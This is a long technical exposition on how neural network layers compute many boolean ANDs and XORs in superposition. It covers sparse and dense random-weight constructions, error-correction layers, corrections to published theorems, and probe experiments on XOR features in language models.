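Theorem 11 gives each AND on the list its own random set of about √(d/s) neurons, so the noise depends on the length of the list as well as the number of features. The printed condition on the noise multiplies by d where it evidently should divide by d, and no layer could satisfy it at the usual input error of 1/√d. The corrected condition agrees with the noise calculation in the paper's proof for error-correction layers, and for a fixed s it allows about d^1.5 ANDs.

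A set of m features has about m²/2 pairwise ANDs. Keeping that number under the theorem's limit of d^1.5 takes a width d of about m^(4/3), which is more neurons than features. For a width of √m to be enough, the theorem would have to cover about d⁴/2 ANDs.

The proof is even more restrictive in how it handles features that appear in many ANDs. It splits the list into groups and, within each group, divides the neurons into separate blocks, one for each feature on one side of the group's pairs. Each block needs room for about √d/s neurons, so there can be at most about s√d blocks. But when the list contains every pair, at least one group needs nearly m blocks, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed s, the argument therefore covers only about √d features, so the width must be of order m², which is no better than using one neuron per pair.

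The composition in the main text does better because different pairs can share neurons freely. Together with the noise calculation above, it supports the abstract's figure of m^(2/3). Neither proof shows that this sparse construction can reach √m. Theorem 2 may still be true as stated, because it requires only that some layer of that width exist, and dense random weights, which Hänni and colleagues analyse separately, appear to avoid the d^1.5 limit.

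## Random weights also make every AND readable

The layers described so far follow a wiring plan that connects each neuron to its own subset of features. In early 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni found signs that a layer with random weights, like one in an untrained network, works too. Their experiment used 100 features and 100 neurons and was reported in the comments on the January post.

They first trained narrow networks on U-AND, and on the same task with exclusive or (XOR) in place of AND, and measured the read-off errors. Then they reset the first layer to random values, froze it, and trained only the read-offs. The errors were comparably small. All but the largest were below 1/4, the smallest worst-case error that a linear estimate of AND can achieve. A linear estimate of XOR can do no better than a constant 1/2, so any success on XOR must come from the random layer. They called the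 evidence weak because they didn't yet know how small an error should count as success.

Hänni then found an argument for why random weights are enough, and Hänni and colleagues published the result that August as Theorem 3.

### Squaring neurons

The idea of the proof comes from neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose the inputs are basis-aligned and every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If wₖ is a neuron's weight on feature k and T is the sum of its weights on the true features, the neuron outputs T². To read off the AND of features k and l, we multiply each neuron's output by wₖwₗ, average over all d neurons, and halve the result.

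With many neurons, the average is close to the mean of wₖwₗT². Expanding T² gives the squared weight of each true feature, plus twice the product of the weights of each pair of true features. If k and l are both true, the expansion includes 2wₖwₗ. Multiplying this term by wₖwₗ gives 2wₖ²wₗ², which has mean 2. Every other term, after the same multiplication, has an odd power of wₖ or wₗ, so its mean is 0 because positive and negative values of that weight are equally likely. If either feature is false, the term 2wₖwₗ doesn't occur and the mean of wₖwₗT² is 0. Halving the average therefore gives about 1 for a true AND and about 0 for a false one, however many features are true.

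Every neuron contributes to the read-off for every pair, whereas the sparse layer has only a few neurons for each pair. A single neuron's contribution is nearly all noise, but the noise averages out across neurons. When both features of a pair are false, the read-off has a standard deviation of about 0.87s/√d around the correct value of 0.

### ReLU neurons

Theorem 3 replaces the square with a ReLU and sets all biases to zero. The read-off for features k and l adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights wₖ and wₗ have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales the total. Hänni and colleagues chose signs for convenience and remark that the product wₖwₗ would also work, because the read-off weight only needs to change sign whenever either of the two weights does.

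If neither feature is true, the neuron's output doesn't depend on wₖ or wₗ. The two weights are as likely to have the same sign as opposite signs, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If only feature k is true, the output depends on wₖ, but wₗ is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the total again averages to zero.

If both features are true, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but positive sums are larger when the signs agree. When no other feature is true, neurons whose two weights have the same sign output 0.80 on average and the rest output 0.33, and this difference is the signal.

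This signal weakens as more features become true. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and a linear function provides no signal about an AND, so a neuron contributes only if its input is close enough to zero for wₖ and wₗ to carry it across the bend. The other true features spread the inputs over a range of about √s, so the share of neurons near the bend is of order 1/√s. The average signal per neuron is 0.23 with two features true, 0.17 with three and 0.083 with ten, or roughly 0.25/√s.

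The noise follows from the size of the outputs. A neuron's output has a root-mean-square value of √(s/2), so averaging d of them leaves noise of about √(s/2d). Dividing by the signal gives a typical read-off error of

2.8·s/√d.

In Hänni and colleagues' proof of the more general Theorem 14, the noise is of order √(ds) and the signal is of order d/√s, which gives an error of order s/√d. The theorem states a smaller error, of order √(s/d). For a fixed s, both are Õ(1/√d), so Theorem 3's width of Õ(1/ε²) still holds.

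The same layer also makes XOR readable. XOR is x + y − 2xy, so it can be read from the AND and the two individual features. Adding the outputs of neurons with a positive wₖ and subtracting the others recovers feature k. This explains why the frozen layer did well on both tasks.

### The worst case

In the earlier example of 1,000 features with three true, a random layer of 10,000 neurons has a typical error of 0.073. The sparse layer does better on most pairs, because its error is only about 0.02 when neither feature is true. But the random layer has no weak pairs that rely on only a handful of neurons, because each read-off averages thousands. Its errors therefore closely follow a normal distribution, whose tails fall off very quickly.

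There are about 83 trillion combinations of a pair of features and an input in which exactly three features are true. At 14,000 neurons, an error of 1/2 is about eight standard deviations, and the expected number of combinations with an error that large is 0.03. Nearly every draw of the weights therefore gives a layer from which every pair's AND can be read correctly on all of these inputs, with one neuron for every 36 pairs.

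The next table compares widths for a worst-case error of 0.1 with three features true. The sparse column repeats the guaranteed width, 144·s³·log m/ε³. The dense column gives estimated widths, chosen to keep the expected number of failures over all pairs and inputs to at most about 0.1.

| m | One neuron per pair | Sparse connections | Dense random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 27 million | 340,000 |
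| 10,000 | 50 million | 36 million | 460,000 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 billion | 45 million | 580,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 54 million | 700,000 |

The gap between the last two columns comes partly from the loose bounds behind the sparse guarantee, which also covers inputs with fewer than three true features. Dense weights also scale better with d. Their worst-case error falls as 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, while the error of the sparse layer's averaging read-off can't fall faster than about d^(−1/3).

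Training sometimes leaves the first layer at its random initial values. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found this in some small networks trained on U-AND with ten or more of 100 features true. Those networks relied entirely on the read-offs, which Newgas classes as a degenerate solution. At those sizes the predicted error is far above 1, so the random layer can't have been computing the ANDs accurately.

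### Keeping the input's length constant

The ReLU signal depends on how many features are true, but the read-off has to use one fixed scale. If the scale is right for three true features, a true AND reads 1.39 when two are true, 0.73 when five are, and 0.49 when ten are. False ANDs still read about 0. Squaring neurons avoid the problem because their signal is the same however many features are true.

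The underlying quantity is the length of the input vector, which is √s when the input is the sum of s perpendicular feature vectors of length 1. Theorem 14 therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length. A designer could guarantee this for the first layer by fixing the number of true features, but that number usually varies in the middle of a longer computation.

Theorem 18 gives a small network that makes the lengths of the inputs nearly equal. Its first layer has random weights, and the sum of its ReLU outputs is proportional to the length of the input, with a relative error of about 1/√d. The second layer uses this sum to approximate √(s₀ − |a|²) with d straight line segments, where |a| is the input's length and √s₀ is the target length. The network then multiplies a fixed random vector v, whose length is close to 1, by this value and adds the result to the original input.

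Because v is nearly perpendicular to the input, Pythagoras's theorem gives a new length of √s₀. With s₀ = 3, for example, an input with one true feature has length 1 and receives √2 times v, which brings it to √3. An input with two true features has length √2 and receives v itself. Since v is also nearly perpendicular to every feature vector, the addition changes each feature's read-off by only about √(s₀/d). (The proof gives the mean ReLU output for a standard normal input as 1/(2√π). It should be 1/√(2π), but rescaling the weights takes care of the difference.)

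The balancing network has a width of order d and adds two layers, so computing all the ANDs now takes three layers instead of one. The extra depth may be avoidable. Several ReLUs with the same input weights but different biases can approximate a square, and the signal from a layer built from such groups wouldn't depend on length. Such a layer would need more neurons.

### Any fixed power of d

Dense weights help most when the inputs are themselves in superposition, where sparse connections allow only about d^1.5 features. For a fixed number of true features s, a random layer with d inputs and d neurons can handle m features with an error of Õ(1/√d), where m can be any fixed power of d, such as d², d³ or d¹⁰ (Corollary 4).

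Squaring neurons again show why. If w is a neuron's list of input weights, its effective weight on feature k is the dot product w·φₖ. The neuron outputs (w·a)², and the read-off multiplies this by (w·φₖ)(w·φₗ), averages and halves. For normally distributed weights and feature vectors of length 1, the mean result is exactly

(φₖ·a)(φₗ·a) + (φₖ·φₗ)|a|²/2.

The first term is the product of the usual estimates of the two features, which gives their AND. The second term is interference. Since |a|² is about s, the size of the interference is at most about sμ/2, where μ is the largest dot product between two feature vectors.

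The ReLU proof is similar. Lemma 17 shows that a neuron's weights on the two features and its input from all the others follow a joint normal distribution, whose covariances are the dot products of the corresponding vectors. Exactly perpendicular vectors would give the three cases described earlier. Small overlaps shift the mean a little, and the readout for an AND whose features are both false is then at most about sμ. For random directions, μ is about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors, so the error from superposition is at most of the same order as the existing noise.

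The number of features, m, hardly matters here because no neuron estimates individual features. A sparsely connected neuron gets noisier as its subset grows, but a dense neuron computes one dot product, w·a, whose typical size is √s regardless of m. m matters only through the largest overlap and the number of read-offs that must all work, and both effects are logarithmic.

With 10,000 neurons and 100 million features, sparse connections gave noise ten times as large as the signal. A dense random layer of the same width has a typical error of about 0.08 when three features are true. Keeping the error below 1/2 for all 5 quadrillion pairs of features, on every input with three true features, would take roughly 50,000 dimensions and neurons.

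This comparison also suggests that the d^1.5 limit comes from the sparse layer's read-off rather than its weights. At that size, each sparse neuron connects to a million features, so its weight vector is the sum of a million random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, which is itself close to a random direction. The neuron's effective weight on feature k is therefore mostly noise and barely depends on whether k belongs to the neuron's subset. The read-off ignores these effective weights because it only averages over the neurons connected to both features of a pair. A read-off that used the signs of the effective weights across all the neurons should recover roughly the dense result.

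For inputs with exactly s true features, setting m = d² in Corollary 4 gives the √m width stated in Theorem 2. The sparse construction doesn't justify that width.

### What a further layer would receive

A random layer makes the ANDs readable but not convenient to use. It doesn't round values towards 0 or 1, so it can roughly double small errors in its inputs, as the one-neuron AND does.

The layer's output also contains much besides the ANDs. When three features are true, the part that adds up the single features accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in output across neurons. The ANDs account for about 16 per cent, and a circuit can't use the rest.

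A boolean circuit also requires selecting particular gates. A stage of width m uses about m ANDs and discards the other m²/2 or so. A d-by-d matrix has only d² weights, so it can't encode an arbitrary choice of many more than d² gates. Corollary 4 can exceed this number because random weights produce every AND at the same faint strength, without selecting any.

### Readable features and used features

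If random weights make every AND and XOR readable, finding one in a real network may be weak evidence of what the network does. Researchers often look for features with linear probes, which are read-offs fitted to labelled examples. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) used such probes on LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model. Marks had set out to disprove Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models commonly represent XORs that have no obvious use.

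Marks took short statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained probes on the activations at the final full stop, 14 layers into the network. One probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This XOR has no natural meaning and no evident use in predicting text. The probe was nevertheless almost perfectly accurate, as were the XOR probes in all his other tests. A probe that detected only whether at least one of these conditions was true would have scored 75 per cent.

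Hänni and colleagues suggest that Theorem 3 could explain this result, since random weights would make such XORs readable by accident. Marks had already run a test that counts against the simplest form of this explanation. He shuffled the weights within each part of the network, which destroys what the network learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75 per cent accuracy.

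This test result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that an accurate read-off exists when few features are active. Marks had to find his read-off by fitting a probe to about 2,400 training examples in a space of 5,120 dimensions, which might be too little data to detect a faint signal. But the XOR was much easier to find in the trained network than in the shuffled one, and random weights alone don't explain that difference.

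A commenter's experiment helps show when the accidental explanation applies. He passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input back to its output. XORs were readable only if the input was highly redundant, made up of many copies of a shorter list. The error formula above explains both results, at least for a single layer. Every entry in such a list is active, so without copies s equals d, and an error of order s/√d is too large. Copying leaves fewer distinct features for the same number of neurons, and the error becomes small once the number of distinct features is well below √d. Whether language models meet this condition depends on how sparse or redundant their features are.

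Others had less success finding XORs, so the effect doesn't seem to be universal. One commenter tried a similar test on product reviews with a different model. Probes for the separate features scored above 90 per cent, but the XOR probe reached at most 75 per cent, a result the commenter described as low-confidence. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, XOR probes beat 75 per cent only in the last layer and only at one point in training.

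Two other explanations involve training. Marks leaned towards the idea that a network computes many useful features that are each slightly correlated with the XOR, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. Newgas proposed in the forum post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND* that learning one boolean operation makes the others readable from the same neurons, much as the random layer serves both AND and XOR. Both explanations fit the shuffled-weights result better than Theorem 3 does, because they rely on learned computation, which shuffling would destroy.

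Marks was also puzzled that probes often carry over reasonably well to new data. Suppose a probe learns to detect feature A from examples in which feature B is always false. On those examples, A and the XOR of A and B have the same value, so the probe may rely on both. If the network represents them equally strongly, their contributions cancel when B is true, and the probe's accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

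The puzzle goes away if XORs are fainter than the features they combine, because a probe would then rely mostly on A itself. In a random ReLU layer, the variance due to a pair of true features is about 0.64/s times the variance due to a single one, or 0.21 times when three features are true. Marks's data show a similar ordering. "Alice" and "not" appeared among the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

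Whatever explains the LLaMA result, the random layer shows that a feature can be readable even if the network doesn't use it. With 1,000 features and 14,000 neurons, the layer allows each of 499,500 ANDs to be read off accurately, even if no later part of the network reads any of them. Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening, for example by changing the activations along the feature's direction and checking whether later computation responds as it should. Hänni and colleagues apply the same caution to sparse autoencoders, which search activations for a large set of feature directions. They warn that even a direction that explains 80 per cent of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the network uses the concept.

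## Chaining layers with error correction

A boolean circuit runs in stages, so a network that emulates it must feed the outputs of one AND layer into the next. In their January 2024 post, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni expected this to work only for sparse circuits with few layers. Commenters on the post pointed out why stacking AND layers directly might fail. That August, Hänni and colleagues removed the limit on depth by following each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which returns the same bits with smaller errors.

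### Objections to stacking AND layers

The January calculation relies on random interference partly cancelling out. One commenter objected that the designer draws the feature vectors only once, so a given set of true features disturbs a given neuron in the same way every time.

In 10,000 dimensions, for example, the dot product of two random feature vectors has a magnitude of about 0.01. About half of the features have a positive dot product with any given feature, averaging 0.008. If a neuron connects to 125 of these and the given feature is true, the interference adds up to 1, as much as a true feature contributes. It would take about 10,000 features picked without regard to sign to produce noise of that size. When all the errors have the same sign, a neuron can connect to only about √d features instead of d. A circuit might happen to need gates on such a group, and in later layers the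 directions depend on what the earlier layers computed. The commenter had no proof that this would break the scheme, but warned that treating systematic effects as noise can make an impossible machine look possible.

The same commenter noticed that ReLU outputs are never negative, so the feature vectors of the computed ANDs can only overlap positively. In the thousand-feature example with p = 0.05, two ANDs that share a feature have about 5% of their neurons in common, compared with 0.25% for two that share none. So if features 1 and 2 are true, the AND of feature 1 with any false feature has a readout of about 0.05 instead of 0. A neuron in the next layer that adds up twenty of these false ANDs receives about 1 instead of 0.

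After discussing this with Mendel, the commenter reported that biases could help, because a constant can cancel the average overlap. But ANDs that share a feature would still overlap more than the rest, and the two thought this might make it hard to find a general recipe for several steps of computation. The commenter also suggested analysing one particular set of weights instead of the distribution they come from. The August proof draws its weights at random but uses the randomness differently.

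### How the correction layer works

Theorem 21 of Hänni and colleagues describes the error-correction layer. Its input is a vector from which each of m bits can be read off with an error of at most ε. For every combination of a feature and a neuron, the designer draws a new weight, which is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and 0 otherwise, where

p = 1/√(ds).

Each feature then connects to about √(d/s) neurons, and each neuron to about m/√(sd) features. Each neuron multiplies the read-offs of its features by their signs, adds them up, and rounds the total to the nearest integer between −2 and 2.

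Suppose a neuron connects to features 2 and 9 with a plus sign and to feature 5 with a minus sign, and only feature 5 is true. If the read-offs for features 2, 9 and 5 are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.97, the total is 0.04 − 0.02 − 0.97 = −0.95, which rounds to −1. The new read-off for feature 5 is found by multiplying the output of each neuron connected to feature 5 by the sign of that connection, then averaging the results. This neuron contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1, the correct value.

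The rounding uses the two-ReLU step that kept errors from growing in a single AND, moved so that it rises from 0 at x = 1/3 to 1 at x = 2/3:

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

Shifted and mirrored copies of this step form a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of every integer from −2 to 2. The staircase has four steps of two ReLUs each, so each of the d rounding neurons consists of eight ReLUs. (The printed formula for the staircase has only one step on the negative side, and the printed scaling makes a true bit read √(s/d) instead of 1. The rest of the proof uses the correct versions.)

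If every neuron's total is within 1/3 of the correct integer, the rounded outputs are exactly what error-free bits would have produced. The layer still adds a new error because the m features share d neurons, but the size of this error doesn't depend on the errors in earlier layers.

### Interference and collisions

A neuron can round to the wrong integer if the errors in its read-offs add up to more than 1/3. Let eₖ be the error in feature k's read-off. The neuron receives the sum of ±eₖ over about m/√(sd) features. The proof assumes nothing about these errors except that each is at most ε in size, so they may all be positive or depend on each other in any way. The signs are new random draws, independent of the errors, and they make the terms partly cancel. The typical size of the sum is therefore at most

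ε·√(m/√(sd)) = ε·√m/(sd)^(1/4).

Up to logarithmic factors, the layer thus tolerates an input error of

ε ≈ (sd)^(1/4)/√m.

The printed theorem instead requires ε to be below d^(1/4)/(√m·s^(1/4)), up to a logarithmic factor. The factor s^(1/4) belongs in the numerator, as the proof's bound on the sum shows. The printed condition is still sufficient, but it is stricter than necessary by a factor of √s, so with four features true it allows half the error that the proof supports.

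These random signs resolve both objections for any pattern of errors determined before the designer draws the signs. In the 10,000-dimensional example, they reduce the combined interference of the 125 features from 1 to about 0.11. The positive overlaps between ANDs cancel in the same way.

Collisions are the other source of error. They occur when true features share neurons, even if all the input errors are zero. Two features have p²d = 1/s neurons in common on average. With s features true, a false feature therefore shares about one of its √(d/s) neurons with them. That neuron contributes 1 or −1 to an average that should be 0, so the new read-off error is about

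√(s/d),

again up to logarithmic factors.

This also explains the choice of p. Denser connections would leave the collision error at about √(s/d), because larger sets share more neurons, but each neuron would receive more noise from the input. With sparser connections, some features would still share a neuron with a true one, and that neuron would have more weight in a smaller set.

When two true features share a neuron, the staircase still represents their total correctly. It fails only if three or more true features push the total above 2 or below −2. The expected number of such neurons is of order d(sp)³ = s^(3/2)/√d, which is below 1 when s is below d^(1/3). The proof relies on this limit, although one line multiplies by √d where it should divide. Hänni and colleagues remark that a longer staircase would give slightly stronger results. Extending it to ±3, for instance, would raise the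 limit on s to about √d.

Lemma 7 summarises the theorem when s grows no faster than a power of log m. Under the lemma, if m is at most about d^1.5 and the input error ε is small enough, of order 1/√d, the layer returns the same bits with error ε/c, where c is a large power of the logarithm. Read literally, this can't hold for every small ε, because repeated corrections would then drive the error to zero, which Corollary 10 of *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* rules out. If there are far more features than dimensions, every linear read-off has an error of at least about 1/√d on some input with just one true feature.

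The lemma makes sense if the input error is small enough for the neurons to round correctly but larger than the error that the layer itself introduces. Both conditions can hold if √(s/d) is below (sd)^(1/4)/√m, or equivalently if m is below about d^1.5/√s. For a fixed s, this is the same d^1.5 limit as for sparse AND layers.

### From one stage to a whole circuit

Theorem 8 combines the two kinds of layer. For a circuit with m bits per stage and a depth L that is at most polynomial in m, it gives a network with 2L layers and a width of

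d = Õ(m^(2/3)·s²).

The network emulates the circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s bits are true at every stage. Shi and colleagues list the result with the same restrictions on sparsity and on the fraction of inputs.

The published proof is a short sketch. Its AND layers rely on Theorem 2, which computes the AND of every pair of features with a fixed error ε. But a correction layer needs a much smaller error, and a circuit stage needs only about m gates. The targeted AND layer of Theorem 11 fits better because it computes only the listed ANDs. It also uses random signs, and its output error is about s/√d. This is larger than a correction layer's error of √(s/d) because s true features can make up to s(s − 1)/2 ANDs true.

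The layers can be chained with two changes. First, the AND layer's neurons have to round, using the step 3·ReLU(u − 4/3) − 3·ReLU(u − 5/3) instead of the printed ReLU(u − 1), where u is the signed total of the read-offs. Otherwise, the bias from noise at the ReLU's threshold can be far larger than s/√d. Second, gates such as OR and XOR also need the individual bits x and y, which an extra block of correction neurons can carry alongside the ANDs. A weighted sum then gives each gate's output, and the next correction layer uses these sums as its read-offs.

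The required width follows from comparing the AND layer's output error with what the correction layer tolerates:

s/√d < (sd)^(1/4)/√m, which gives d > m^(2/3)·s.

With the stricter printed tolerance, the same comparison gives m^(2/3)·s^(5/3). The factor of s² in Theorem 8 is large enough under either tolerance, but the sketch doesn't show where it comes from. It can't come from Lemma 7, which the sketch cites, because that lemma covers only values of s so small that the Õ absorbs every power of s.

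The exponent of s in the width strongly affects when the network is narrower than the circuit. At the printed width, and ignoring logarithms, the network is narrower only if s is below m^(1/6), or 10 for a million bits per stage. If a width of m^(2/3)·s is enough, the limit rises to m^(1/3), or 100. In both cases, any network narrower than its circuit also satisfies the other condition, that s is below d^(1/3).

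Adding layers doesn't reduce accuracy, because every correction layer resets the error to about √(s/d). Each layer does add a chance of failure, since its random weights might be unsuitable for a given input, but this probability is negligible for a single layer and remains negligible when summed over polynomially many layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also prevents errors from accumulating, by thresholding every bit back to exactly 0 or 1 between layers.

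Separate correction layers may not be necessary. If the AND neurons round, an AND layer removes incoming errors as a correction layer does, and its tolerance is also about (sd)^(1/4)/√m. By the calculation above, AND layers (with their extra blocks for individual bits) could follow one another directly at a width of about m^(2/3)·s, which would halve the depth. Correction layers still help at finite sizes because they leave smaller errors.

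### One cycle in numbers

In this example, a circuit has m = 2 million bits per stage, of which at most s = 4 are true, and each layer of the network emulating it has d = 1 million rounding neurons. For simplicity, every gate is an AND and each bit feeds about two gates. Each feature then connects to 500 neurons in a correction layer. The table shows how the typical error changes over one cycle, starting with the output of a correction layer.

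| Point in the cycle | Order of the error | Typical size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-offs of the bits | √(s/d) | 0.002 |
| Input to an AND neuron | read-off error × √(2m/√(sd)) | 0.09 |
| Read-offs of the ANDs | at most s/√d | 0.002 |
| Input to a correction neuron | read-off error × √(m/√(sd)) | 0.06 |
| Read-offs after correction | √(s/d) | 0.002 |

The first value comes from false features sharing neurons with true ones. A false feature shares about one of its 500 neurons with the four true features, so its read-off is typically wrong by 1/500. A few of the 2 million features share more neurons, and the largest error is about 0.014.

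Each AND has a set of 500 neurons, and its read-off uses the 125 or so on which both inputs have a plus sign. Four true ANDs activate about 500 neurons in total, and one in sixteen false ANDs has one of these among its 125. Such an AND has a read-off of 1/125, or 0.008, while most of the others have a read-off of exactly 0, so the typical error is 0.002. This is below the bound of s/√d = 0.004 because at most four ANDs can be true here, fewer than the six possible pairs. An AND neuron adds up about 2,000 of these read-offs with random signs, so the noise is about 0.002 × √2,000 = 0.09. This is well below 1/3, so nearly every neuron gives the correct output.

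All these errors are positive, as the commenter pointed out. A correction neuron reads about 1,000 ANDs, and their average error is 0.0005. Without random signs, the errors would add up to about 0.5, and most neurons would round incorrectly. Random signs make the errors mostly cancel, so the sum is typically 0.06, and usually none of the million neurons rounds incorrectly on a given input. The new read-offs again have an error of about 0.002, so the next stage starts with errors of the same size as this one did.

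Collisions between true features are rare at this size. Only one or two of the million neurons connect to two of the four true features, and about one input in 2,000 has a neuron connected to three of them.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, the condition d > m^(2/3)·s would allow 125 million bits, but in practice the layers fail at far fewer. At 50 million bits, noise would push more than a quarter of the correction neurons out of the safe range. The read-off errors after correction would be several times larger than before, and the next AND layer would receive more noise than signal.

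The correction layer also needs many ReLUs, eight per rounding neuron. In the example, it has 8 million ReLUs for 2 million bits, whereas a layer outside superposition could compute each AND with a single ReLU. Only the vector passed between layers is smaller, with 1 million entries instead of 2 million. If the noise level stays the same, m can grow as d^1.5, so the bits eventually outnumber the ReLUs and the theorem's advantage in width appears, but only beyond about 130 million bits per stage.

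### Which circuits stay sparse

The sparsity condition requires few true bits at every stage, not just in the input. Sorting networks, which sort a list by repeatedly comparing pairs, satisfy this condition if their input does. Comparing two bits x and y outputs x ∧ y and x ∨ y, which have the same total as x and y, so the number of true bits never changes. The network moves all the true bits to one end, so its outputs show how many there were.

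One standard design sorts 2²⁰ (about a million) bits in 210 stages. If five bits start out true, exactly five are true after every stage. Theorem 8 then gives a network with 420 layers and a width of about 260,000, ignoring logarithms and constants. By comparison, a width of m^(2/3)·s would be about 52,000.

OR gates can quickly destroy sparsity if each bit feeds two of them. The number of true bits can double at each stage, so an input with four true bits can make all 2²⁰ bits true after 18 stages. The theorem doesn't apply to such a circuit once more than s bits are true, even though every gate is simple and the input is sparse.

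A network can handle a NOT gate by carrying x and letting the next gate use NOT x, which is 1 − x. For example, y AND NOT x is y − xy. The network can therefore replace a bit that is nearly always true with its opposite, which is nearly always false. This doesn't help with circuits that scramble their input, as hash functions do, because about half the bits and about half their opposites are true at every stage.

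The simplest version of the AND-layer proof also requires each bit to feed only a few gates, at most a power of log m. Otherwise, a single true bit could connect to most of the neurons in the layer. For bits that feed more gates, the proof is subject to the same limit of about s√d blocks of neurons that kept it from covering all pairs, so it doesn't cover every circuit with m gates per stage. Copying such a bit so that each copy feeds only a few gates wouldn't fix this, since all the copies would be true at once and count towards s.

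### The remaining objections

The proof first fixes the circuit and an input, then chooses the weights at random. The weights almost certainly work for that input, however unusual it is. For a fixed s, there are few enough sparse inputs that some choice of weights works for all of them, so Theorem 8 doesn't need its exception for a negligible fraction of inputs. The existence of such weights also answers the commenter's request to consider one particular set. Hänni and colleagues extend the argument to values of s that grow as a power of log m.

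If s grows as a power of m, there are too many inputs for this argument. The network then works on nearly all sparse inputs, but someone who knows the weights might find one on which it fails. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a paper on the geometry of computation in superposition, draws the same distinction between reliability and robustness. Its reliability results assume that the set of true features is chosen independently of the feature vectors, so they can fail if an adversary matches the two.

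Systematic interference is still a reasonable concern for trained networks. In the construction, the designer draws new random signs for each layer after the circuit and the earlier layers are fixed. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the overlaps between the features a neuron combines may well reinforce each other. They may also cancel better than random overlaps would, and we can't tell from the theorem which to expect.

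There is some weak evidence that trained networks correct errors. If they do, changing the activations should have little effect on the output until the change is large enough to flip a bit. Hänni and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Heimersheim and Mendel, which found that small changes to the activation vectors of GPT-2 small, an early language model, hardly affected its output. Error correction would produce this insensitivity, but it could have other causes. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a study of a small trained network, leaves open whether anything like these correction layers would appear in deeper networks.

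In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research extended the construction from single gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) found in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that errors in this version grow too quickly with depth, and they published a modified construction to fix this.

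## A second construction that thresholds after each stage

Hänni and colleagues' networks for sparse circuits need about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, so d neurons handle about d^1.5 features. In September 2024, a month after that result, Adler and Shavit published *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which gives a construction that handles nearly d² features. Each stage of their construction ends by setting every neuron to exactly 0 or 1, so the next stage starts without error.

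The task is to compute m′ chosen pairwise ANDs of m inputs when at most two inputs are true. The inputs and outputs are in superposition and have the same form, so each stage's outputs can be the next stage's inputs.

### A set of neurons for every wanted AND

Each feature has its own random set of neurons, whose size is on the order of log m′. A neuron is 1 if it belongs to a true feature's set, and 0 otherwise. A feature is read off by averaging the neurons in its set. The average is 1 for a true feature and usually exactly 0 for a false one, because such small sets rarely share a neuron. If a false feature's set shares one neuron with a true feature's set, its average is about 1/log m′.

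The random-subset layer of January 2024 computes the AND of two inputs on the neurons that both inputs connect to. Adler and Shavit call this arrangement input channels, because each input's set of neurons doesn't depend on which ANDs the circuit needs. Their own construction mainly uses output channels, where each AND the circuit needs gets a random set of about log m′ neurons, and both of its inputs connect to every neuron in that set. An input that occurs in several ANDs connects to all of their sets. The targeted AND layer of Hänni and colleagues also gives each needed AND its own set, but a much larger one, of about √(d/s) neurons.

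A stage works as follows:

1. Read off every input by averaging over its set.
2. At each neuron, add the read-offs of the inputs that connect to it, and let the neuron fire only if the total indicates two true inputs.
3. Read off every AND by averaging over its output channel.
4. Draw a new random set for every AND. At each neuron, add the read-offs of the ANDs whose new sets contain it, and threshold the total.

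The network never stores all the individual read-offs, which would take one neuron each. As in the earlier layers, one matrix both averages and adds, so a stage needs only two d-by-d matrices.

Thresholding a value x takes two ReLU steps: y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is exactly 0 for x up to 1/4 and exactly 1 from 3/4 upwards. (The paper describes this as a cut at 1/2, but values between 1/4 and 3/4 can come out as fractions, so the noise has to stay below 1/4.)

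Step 2 needs a small repair. The printed algorithm subtracts 1 from the total and applies a ReLU, which lets noise through when exactly one of a neuron's inputs is true, as in the earlier AND layers. An input that occurs in many ANDs causes this at many neurons, and the combined noise can exceed what step 4 can remove. Subtracting 5/4 and then thresholding fixes this.

### Four inputs by hand

Suppose the inputs are A, B, C and D, the wanted ANDs are A ∧ B and C ∧ D, and there are twelve neurons. The input sets are

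- A: 1, 2, 3, 4
- B: 4, 5, 6, 7
- C: 7, 8, 9, 10
- D: 1, 10, 11, 12

The output channel of A ∧ B is neurons 1 to 4, and that of C ∧ D is neurons 4 to 7, so the two channels share neuron 4. For step 4, A ∧ B gets a new set of neurons, 2, 5, 8 and 11, and C ∧ D gets 3, 6, 9 and 12.

| Step | A and B true | A and C true |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons at the start | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4, 7 to 10 |
| Read-offs of A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
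| Total at neurons 1–3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total at neuron 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total at neurons 5–7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neurons that fire after thresholding | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| Read-offs of A ∧ B, C ∧ D | 1, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Active neurons at the end | 2, 5, 8, 11 | none |

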